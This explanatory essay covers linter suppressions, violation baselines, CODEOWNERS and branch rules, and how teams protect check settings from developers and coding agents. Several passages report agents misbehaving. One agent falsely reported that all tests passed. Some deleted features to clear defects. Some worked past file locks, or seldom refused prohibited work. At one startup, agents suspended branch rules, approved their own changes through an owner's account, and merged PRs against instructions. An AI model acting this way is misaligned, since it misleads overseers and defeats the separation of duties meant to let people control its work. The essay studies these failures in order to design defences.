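The rule doesn't check whether a reason is meaningful. "Legacy code" has eleven characters and would satisfy the strict minimum. A Rust forum post, *Don't allow, expect! (and be reasonable)*, recommends the equivalent rule in the linter Clippy and jokingly gives "I just like them, okay?" as an example reason. Clippy's rule would accept this, because it requires only that a reason be present.

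Developers can also suppress the rule that requires a reason. For projects where strict typing is difficult, typescript-eslint suggests using ESLint disable comments in specific cases instead of turning the rule off. ESLint allows and recommends adding a reason to these comments, but doesn't require one by default.

### A baseline that can shrink

When a team turns on a new rule in an old codebase, it may face thousands of existing violations. A baseline is a record of these violations that lets the team enforce the rule on new code first. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes one that works by counting. The team sets the rule to "error" and runs `eslint --suppress-all --fix`, which repairs what it can and records the rest in a file:

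```json
{
  "src/checkout.js": {
    "eqeqeq": { "count": 2 }
  }
}
```

From then on, ESLint compares the current number of violations with the recorded one:

| `eqeqeq` violations in `checkout.js` | What ESLint does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Reports all three and fails |
| 2 | Reports nothing |
| 1 | Fails until somebody updates the record |

In the first case, ESLint reports all three violations because it can't identify the new one. In the last case, the developer has fixed a violation and, according to ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions*, must run `eslint --prune-suppressions` to lower the count recorded in the baseline. After that, the check fails if the file returns to two violations.

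Counting violations does not detect when one replaces another. If a developer fixes a harmless comparison and adds a dangerous one in the same file, the count is still two, so ESLint reports nothing. An earlier baseline tool from TikTok records the block of code containing a violation instead of a count. A record for `.Car.drive` covers violations of a given rule in the `drive` method of the class `Car`. This is narrower than a whole file, but a new violation of the same rule in the same method goes unreported. Kevin Yang, in *Bulk Suppressions*, accepts this as a reasonable trade-off. He rejected line numbers because everyday edits and merges would make them wrong.

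The ESLint baseline also isn't a strict limit. The documentation describes nothing to stop a developer from running `--suppress-all` again, which would add the new violations to the baseline file. In the diff, a recorded count would change from 2 to 3, for example. The baseline therefore prevents the number of suppressed violations from growing only if somebody controls changes to that file.

A developer can also avoid the baseline by adding an ordinary suppression comment. Yang wanted to keep such comments rare enough that reviewers would notice them and ask for a justification. He worried that thousands of automatically added comments would undermine that habit, so TikTok stored its old violations in a separate file. He gives no figures on whether reviewers asked more questions or developers added fewer comments.

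All five rules together would still allow the suppression in the tax function, `# noqa: BLE001`. It hides a current warning, so it isn't useless or expired, and it names the rule it suppresses. Its author could add "a missing file means no tax", which is a real reason but doesn't cover a badly typed rate. Because the suppression is a comment in the code, the violation wouldn't count against a baseline.

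### Has any of these rules reduced suppression?

No controlled study appears to have compared teams with and without any of the five rules, and none appears to have counted suppressions before and after a rule was introduced. The lack of studies doesn't mean the rules fail. Companies could calculate the effect from their own version histories, and some may have reported it in places researchers seldom cite.

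The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Klöckner (2024), in *Enable, fix RUF100 (unused noqa)*, turned on Ruff's check for unused suppressions in one project and fixed what it found, in a commit with 57 listed changes. No later count shows whether unused suppressions then built up more slowly. According to the Linux patch series, Rust's `#[expect]` had already helped to clean up code, but the series gives no number.

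Both examples involve comments that developers no longer needed. Deleting every useless suppression would have halved the total in the ten Python projects, so a team that judged its new rule by the number of comments could easily mistake that cleanup for a large success.

Exclusions from security rules can accumulate when nobody has the job of reviewing them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* followed the rules in one public repository for nine years, during which maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. After allowing for exclusions still present when the study ended, the paper estimates that 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the repository's only protection against an attack technique as in other rules, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

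The paper's explanation is that someone has the task of adding exclusions when false alarms appear, but nobody is responsible for removing them. In one example, a maintainer excluded certain accounts because software upgrades were triggering false alarms, and wrote that reason beside the exclusion. The reason was sound, but there was no record of when to reconsider it. The same could well happen with linter suppressions. If so, requiring a reason would help the first reviewer more than it would help with later cleanup. The study supports the paper's explanation, but it covers a different kind of rule and doesn't compare policies, so it doesn't test a remedy.

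Crash data from Uber shows that suppressing a checker's errors can let crashes through. *NullAway* (Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan, 2019) describes a tool that checks Java programs for code that might try to use a value that doesn't exist, a common cause of crashes. Such crashes were uncommon in a month of data from Uber's Android apps, which used the tool. Of those that did occur, 17% came from code where a developer had deliberately suppressed the tool's error, and 64% came from outside libraries that it didn't check. The paper doesn't relate the crashes to the number of suppressions, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how risky a typical suppression is.

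Uber also had a mild suppression audit. Developers can use the annotation `@Initializer` to tell NullAway that a method always runs before the others in its class, which the tool then assumes without checking. When a developer added a new use of the annotation, Uber's code review system automatically commented on the risk. Banerjee and colleagues don't report whether developers then used the annotation less.

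Without much effort, a company with many repositories could test whether requiring reasons reduces the number of new suppressions that hide real problems. It could require reasons in a randomly chosen half of the repositories for six months, then compare the two halves. The test should include only repositories where the analyzer can block a merge. Elsewhere, developers can often ignore a warning without suppressing it, so there might be few suppressions for the rule to affect. *How developers engage with static analysis tools in different contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) reports that 66% of 176 open-source projects defined how contributors should use analyzers, but only 37% enforced it.

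### Improving the checks instead

About two-thirds of the suppressions in the Java annotations and Python comments described earlier silenced warnings that were false or didn't matter. Improving or removing the rules behind these warnings would take away the reason to suppress them. Google, for example, uses the rate of effective false positives to decide which analyzers to keep, and it switched off its unreliable HTML linter.

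Google's published figures on fixes come from a cleanup campaign, not from the removal of a noisy rule. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings, but developers fixed only 16%. Many reported warnings therefore went unfixed, which suggests that inaccuracy isn't the only obstacle.

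Facebook's experience suggests that timing also affects whether developers fix warnings. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues report that Facebook first ran its analyzer, Infer, overnight and assigned the results to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Infer instead commented on new changes during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis was the same. This is a before-and-after comparison in one company without a control group, but the difference is so large that timing very probably explains much of it.

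The Facebook result measures fixes and not suppressions, and the two can rise together. These invented numbers would fit the published rates:

| What happens to 100 warnings (invented) | Overnight list | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix the code | 0 | 70 |
| Developers suppress the warning | 0 | 15 |
| Developers ignore the warning | 100 | 15 |

Developers had little reason to suppress warnings on a list they could ignore, so moving the warnings to code review would be a clear improvement, even though suppressions rose from 0 to 15. The share of warnings that developers fix measures success better here than the number they suppress.

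Uber moved its check even earlier. Its previous tool was so slow that it ran only at code review, but its replacement, NullAway, runs every time a developer builds the code. In tests on 18 open-source projects, builds took 1.15 times as long on average with NullAway, and 2.8 to 5.1 times as long with comparable tools.

NullAway's designers also accepted some theoretical gaps to reduce false alarms. For example, the tool assumes that calling a method never changes other data, which is sometimes untrue. Without such assumptions, it produced significantly more warnings, and none of the crashes in the month of data resulted from the assumptions. This is good evidence that a team can make a check less noisy without losing much protection. Banerjee and colleagues didn't count suppressions before and after the change of tool, so their results don't show that developers suppressed fewer warnings.

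### How a limit can backfire

A rule that makes one kind of suppression harder leaves the others as easy as before. If a TypeScript developer must write a reason for `@ts-expect-error`, changing a type to `any` may become the quicker way to get rid of an error. A team can restrict that too. In Python, for example, mypy's `--disallow-any-explicit` option reports every annotation that uses `Any`, but a developer can then leave out the annotation unless the team also turns on the option that requires one.

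Counting only suppression comments would miss a switch to `any`. Suppose a new rule cuts new suppression comments from 50 a month to 20, while new uses of `any` rise from 10 to 35. Comments fall by 60%, but the combined total falls only from 60 to 55. The checks may even be weaker than before, since the effect of `any` can spread to other code.

Strict bans can also push suppressions into the settings, where they usually cover more code. ESLint's `noInlineConfig` option disables all suppression comments. A developer with one false positive then has to rewrite correct code or use the settings file to turn off the rule for at least the whole file. ESLint's advice to use settings files instead of comments whenever possible has a similar drawback. It makes sense for a rule that doesn't suit a project, but for a single false positive, a comment with a reason weakens the check less.

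Nobody seems to have measured a shift from narrow suppressions to broad ones after a team introduced a limit. The closest evidence about people is from a developer who told Tómasdóttir and colleagues that he permanently turned off rules that needed too many suppression comments. He replaced narrow suppressions with a broad one, but by choice rather than because of a ban.

The nearest evidence on agents comes from Wynter's experiment, where agents that couldn't edit the rule files often removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. The experiment had no comparison group that could edit them, so we can't tell whether the restriction caused the deletions. An agent under a strict limit on suppressions might also damage correct code to clear a false alarm, as the models did in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues.

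The risk that a rule backfires probably depends on what it demands. Deleting a useless suppression comment or naming the suppressed check takes seconds, so a developer gains little by avoiding either requirement. A fixed limit on suppressions is more likely to backfire, because a developer who has reached it can't add even a justified one without removing another.

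## Protecting the settings from the people and agents they check

A limit on suppressions does little if a developer who reaches it can raise it, and other check settings have the same weakness. Organizations usually handle such conflicts of interest through separation of duties, which in software means that a second person must approve a change. Likewise, nobody should be able to single-handedly change a check on their own work. Settings are protected if changing them requires approval from a named person or access to something outside the repository.

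### Owners, branch rules and outside checks

The online shop could name owners for its settings in a file called `CODEOWNERS`, in the repository's `.github` folder:

```
*            @shop/developers
ruff.toml    @dana
/.github/    @dana
```

Each line gives a file name pattern and the people or teams who own the matching files. Dana owns the linter settings and everything in `.github`, which includes the pipeline files and `CODEOWNERS` itself. When a pull request changes one of these files, GitHub asks Dana for a review. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, Dana's approval is optional unless an administrator requires owner approval for merging.

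Small mistakes can undo the protection. The last matching line takes precedence, so moving the `*` line to the bottom would return ownership of the settings to all the developers. If the team misspells Dana's username, GitHub assigns no owner. Adding a second owner to a line makes approval easier to get, because either owner can give it. The file must also list every file that can contain settings. Ruff, for example, also reads `pyproject.toml` and `.ruff.toml`, which Dana doesn't own here. However, an author can't escape Dana's review by deleting Dana's name in the same pull request, because GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the branch that the pull request would change.

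Branch rules include the merge gate and can also require a pull request for every change. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) recommends them for the main branch of any project with several contributors and says they should need little or no upkeep. But a rule that requires a check called `lint` identifies that check only by name. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a startup that split its required check into several jobs and kept the old name, `test`. The change was legitimate, but GitHub's records don't show what a required check contained at a given time. A change that dropped half the tests would also have satisfied the rule, so the pipeline files need an owner too.

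A team can also keep settings where a pull request can't change them. GitHub, for example, stores branch rules separately from the code, and only an administrator can change them. Keeping a linter preset in another repository gives weaker protection, because the local settings file can usually override the preset, and in many JavaScript projects it does.

Finally, a team can run the original checks on the proposed code:

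```
git show origin/main:ruff.toml > /tmp/ruff.toml
ruff check --config /tmp/ruff.toml .
```

The first command copies the linter settings from the main branch. The second applies them to the pull request's code, even if the pull request changed its own settings file. These commands must run from a pipeline that the pull request can't edit. To loosen a rule, a team then has to merge that change first, in a separate pull request, so reviewers judge it apart from the code that would benefit.

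The table shows how three of these protections would handle edits that let the tax function through:

| Edit in the pull request | Required `lint` check | Dana as owner | Run with the original settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off `BLE001` in `ruff.toml` | Passes | Needs Dana's approval | Fails |
| Skip the lint job in the pipeline file | Passes | Needs Dana's approval | Fails |
| Add `# noqa: BLE001` to the function | Passes | Needs no extra approval | Passes |

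Ruff can ignore suppression comments during the separate run, but it would then also report every justified one.

An experiment with coding agents shows why a separate run can be useful for tests as well. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave agents programming tasks and kept a set of tests where they couldn't read them. When OpenAI's Codex CLI worked under a one-page file of written rules, it reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did. The agent had applied one of the rules more broadly than the task required, a reading Dhuri considers defensible. Its own tests reflected the same misunderstanding and passed, but the hidden tests exposed it.

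### How many projects enforce their rules

Of the 176 open-source projects that Vassallo and colleagues studied, about 116 had a rule on using analyzers, but only 65 enforced it. In the other 50 or so, a contributor could ignore the rule and still get a change merged. Even the 65 may not have protected their settings, because a project can block every change that fails the linter and still let anyone edit the linter's configuration.

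Code owners are less common. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found a `CODEOWNERS` file in 675 of the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories as of October 2024. Of the 645 valid files, 64% had a `*` line covering the whole repository, and 7% had a line for `/.github/`. Only 16 files (2.5%) named `CODEOWNERS` itself, but more than that protect it, because a `*` line also covers `CODEOWNERS` unless a later line overrides it.

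Many of these repositories probably don't require the owners' approval. Lulla and colleagues couldn't check this directly because GitHub doesn't reveal the history of the relevant settings, so they calculated how often owners approved changes to their files in 120 repositories that name individual owners. In the median repository, an owner had approved 41% of the pull requests, and only 15 repositories reached 90%. If approval had been mandatory, most repositories should have been close to 100%.

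### What protection changes among people

Lulla and colleagues also followed 222 repositories for a year before and after they adopted code owners, and found no general slowdown. The time to merge a pull request jumped at adoption in 17% of repositories and dropped in 18%, and most of the others showed no statistically significant change. Over the following year, the trend in merge time bent downward more often than upward, but the split was 23 to 18 among repositories with a significant change in trend, which could easily be chance. We can learn little from these results about how much mandatory approval slows merging if most of the repositories didn't require it.

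Naming owners had a clearer effect on who did the reviewing. In the repositories that named individual owners, those owners did 26% more review work per pull request after adoption, while the total per pull request rose by only 2%, so the change mostly moved work to them from other people. A team may want this for settings files, since few developers know what a given linter option does.

Lulla and colleagues cite studies that link concentrated code ownership to fewer defects, but in most such research an "owner" is someone who wrote a substantial part of the code. By contrast, 79% of the individuals named in `CODEOWNERS` files were not among their repository's 100 most frequent contributors. Even if files written mostly by a few people have fewer defects, that doesn't imply that requiring someone else to approve changes would reduce defects.

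No published study appears to have measured whether code owners, branch rules or enforced linters reduce the number of edits that weaken checks, or how they affect suppression comments.

Manji provides evidence for the more modest claim that enforcement makes a team follow its own procedure. While administrators at the startup could bypass the approval requirement, GitHub's records showed both approval from a second account and a passing check for the exact version merged in 103 of 391 merges (26%). After the company enforced the rule for everyone, the records showed both for all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by an automated dependency updater. Part of the increase reflects a change of policy, since the team had not committed to the rule during most of the earlier period. The comparison also doesn't show whether the code improved or fewer checks were weakened.

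### Written instructions for agents

Agents usually read a team's `AGENTS.md` file at the start of a session. DAPLab's *Vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026), a post from a Columbia University lab, argues that written rules for agents fail because they aren't binding. That is an opinion, and the studies' findings are more mixed.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), "guardrails" are written prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", that nothing enforced. The study compared them with positive instructions, such as "follow code style". It measured how many bug-fixing tasks Claude Code completed, not whether it followed either kind of instruction.

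On 58 tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time without a rules file and 57% to 64% of the time with one. Randomly chosen rules did as well as carefully written ones. The researchers then removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and repeated 35 tasks. All three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions, and all four that seemed to hurt were positive instructions. This pattern is only suggestive, because it disappears when only changes of more than ten percentage points in the success rate are counted. A ban on new dependencies seemed to help in this test, but when it was the only rule in another test, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it could normally solve.

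One of the 18 rules was "Do not change the project's build or test configuration". Removing it changed the success rate by at most five points. Zhang and colleagues didn't count edits to configuration files, so the rule may have prevented many of them or none.

*AgentGuard* (2026) also uses "guardrail" to mean written text. One of its rules lets an agent edit a failing test only when the user has explicitly asked it to correct the test. The paper states that its rules don't block any action or change what the agent's tools can do.

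Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, directly measured whether agents follow instructions. They turned the instructions in real projects' files into scripts that could test whether a change complied. Across 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories, agents followed the instructions more often than not. But the results split sharply between instructions that agents followed consistently and ones they almost never followed, so the average is a poor guide for a team that cares about one particular instruction.

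Agents may be worst at following rules that require them to hold back, such as a rule against editing settings. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on repositories with policies about AI contributions. Without reminders, the agents sometimes complied with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never with rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it off. This was partly because they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. Even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, three of the four agents never refused, and the fourth refused at most 10% of the time.

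In another 2026 experiment, agents often completed tasks despite locks on the files they needed to change, but stopped doing so when the prompt told them to report the obstacle. It isn't clear why telling agents to report worked there when handing off work failed in the study of contribution rules. A team that protects its settings should probably still tell its agents to report when they need a change, since this adds only one sentence to the prompt.

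### Comparing instructions with enforcement

Dhuri set out to compare a written rule with an enforced one. Three agents were tempted with forbidden shortcuts, such as a web address that would have completed the job. Some had a file with a rule against the shortcut, and some had no file. A filter between the agents and the service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the written rule and 2 with it, and the filter blocked every attempt. Those numbers are too small to show whether the rule helped. Dhuri had planned to run the same tests without the filter, but a scripting error prevented it. In a third group, which had a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

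The experiment therefore can't show how much a written rule reduces attempts. It does show the practical advantage of enforcement, because the filter worked the same way whatever the agent had read. This was possible because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. A team can likewise list its settings files, but not every unjustified suppression.

None of Dhuri's boundaries involved a linter or a test suite. Dhuri also switched off the agents' permission prompts, which vendors provide to control what an agent does, so the results don't show how many attempts those prompts would have stopped.

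Written rules can also have side effects. The rule that Codex CLI applied too broadly cut its score on the hidden tests from 99% to 68%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Locking a settings file wouldn't make an agent misinterpret the rest of its task this way, though it could still keep the agent from finishing.

### When an agent uses the owner's account

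Owner approval protects the settings only if a person decides what the owner's account approves. At Manji's startup, agents worked through the technical lead's GitHub account. Of the 263 merges that met the approval rule, 71 (27%) had no approval except one that an agent submitted through that account. The lead may have made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but neither GitHub nor the company recorded which. An agent with Dana's login could approve its own change to `ruff.toml`, and the history would show an ordinary review by Dana.

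The same account had administrator rights, and before the final period agents had used it to suspend the branch rules for individual merges. The agents could therefore switch off checks on their own work, which separation of duties is supposed to prevent. Written instructions hadn't made up for the missing technical control. The company recorded 45 standing corrections to its agents' behavior, of which 35 were only written down, 7 were partly backed by technical controls and 3 were fully backed by them. In one case, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

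Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners, requiring an owner's approval, and letting only people change branch rules. An agent could still propose and comment on changes to the settings, but its approval wouldn't count. The company had not yet tried this arrangement, though it follows from how GitHub counts owner approvals.

### What protection costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. At Manji's startup, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22 hours after the approval rule took effect. But the company also began merging changes one at a time, reorganized its tests and worked through a large backlog, so Manji doesn't attribute the rise to the rule.

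Protecting only the settings should cause much less delay, because people seldom change them. In the survey by Vassallo and colleagues, 56% of developers said they configured their analyzers only at the start of a project, and another 16% said they never did. Agents may create more work for an owner. A team that receives 100 agent pull requests a week could expect about seven approval requests at the rate Ghaleb found for pipeline files, plus any for linter settings. Seven short reviews are manageable, but an urgent fix may have to wait if the only owner is on vacation. The median repository in the study by Lulla and colleagues named one individual owner.

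Another risk is that reviewers approve changes out of habit. GitHub can cancel an approval when someone adds a commit, so that nobody can add an unreviewed change after the approval. At Manji's startup, this setting canceled 106 approvals in under three weeks, 29 of them only because a branch had taken in recent changes from the main branch. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". Reviewers who do this often may stop looking closely, and a new line in a settings file is easy to miss.

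Giving owners fewer files would reduce the number of review requests. In repositories where owners covered at most 10% of the files, 11% of pull requests touched an owned file, compared with 93% where owners covered at least 90%. But Lulla and colleagues found almost no difference between narrow and broad ownership in how often owners took part when a change affected their files. They did not measure how carefully owners reviewed, so narrow ownership might still improve the quality of reviews.

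Protecting the settings doesn't stop developers or agents from adding suppression comments and type escapes elsewhere in the code. `CODEOWNERS` can't flag only these changes for review, because it matches file names and not the lines that a pull request adds. Some will probably add a comment when they can no longer turn off a rule. That would often be an improvement, because a comment on the tax function hides one kind of warning on one line, whereas turning off `BLE001` hides it throughout the project. The comment also appears in the diff beside the code it affects. A team that counted only suppression comments would see the number rise and might wrongly conclude that the protection had made things worse.
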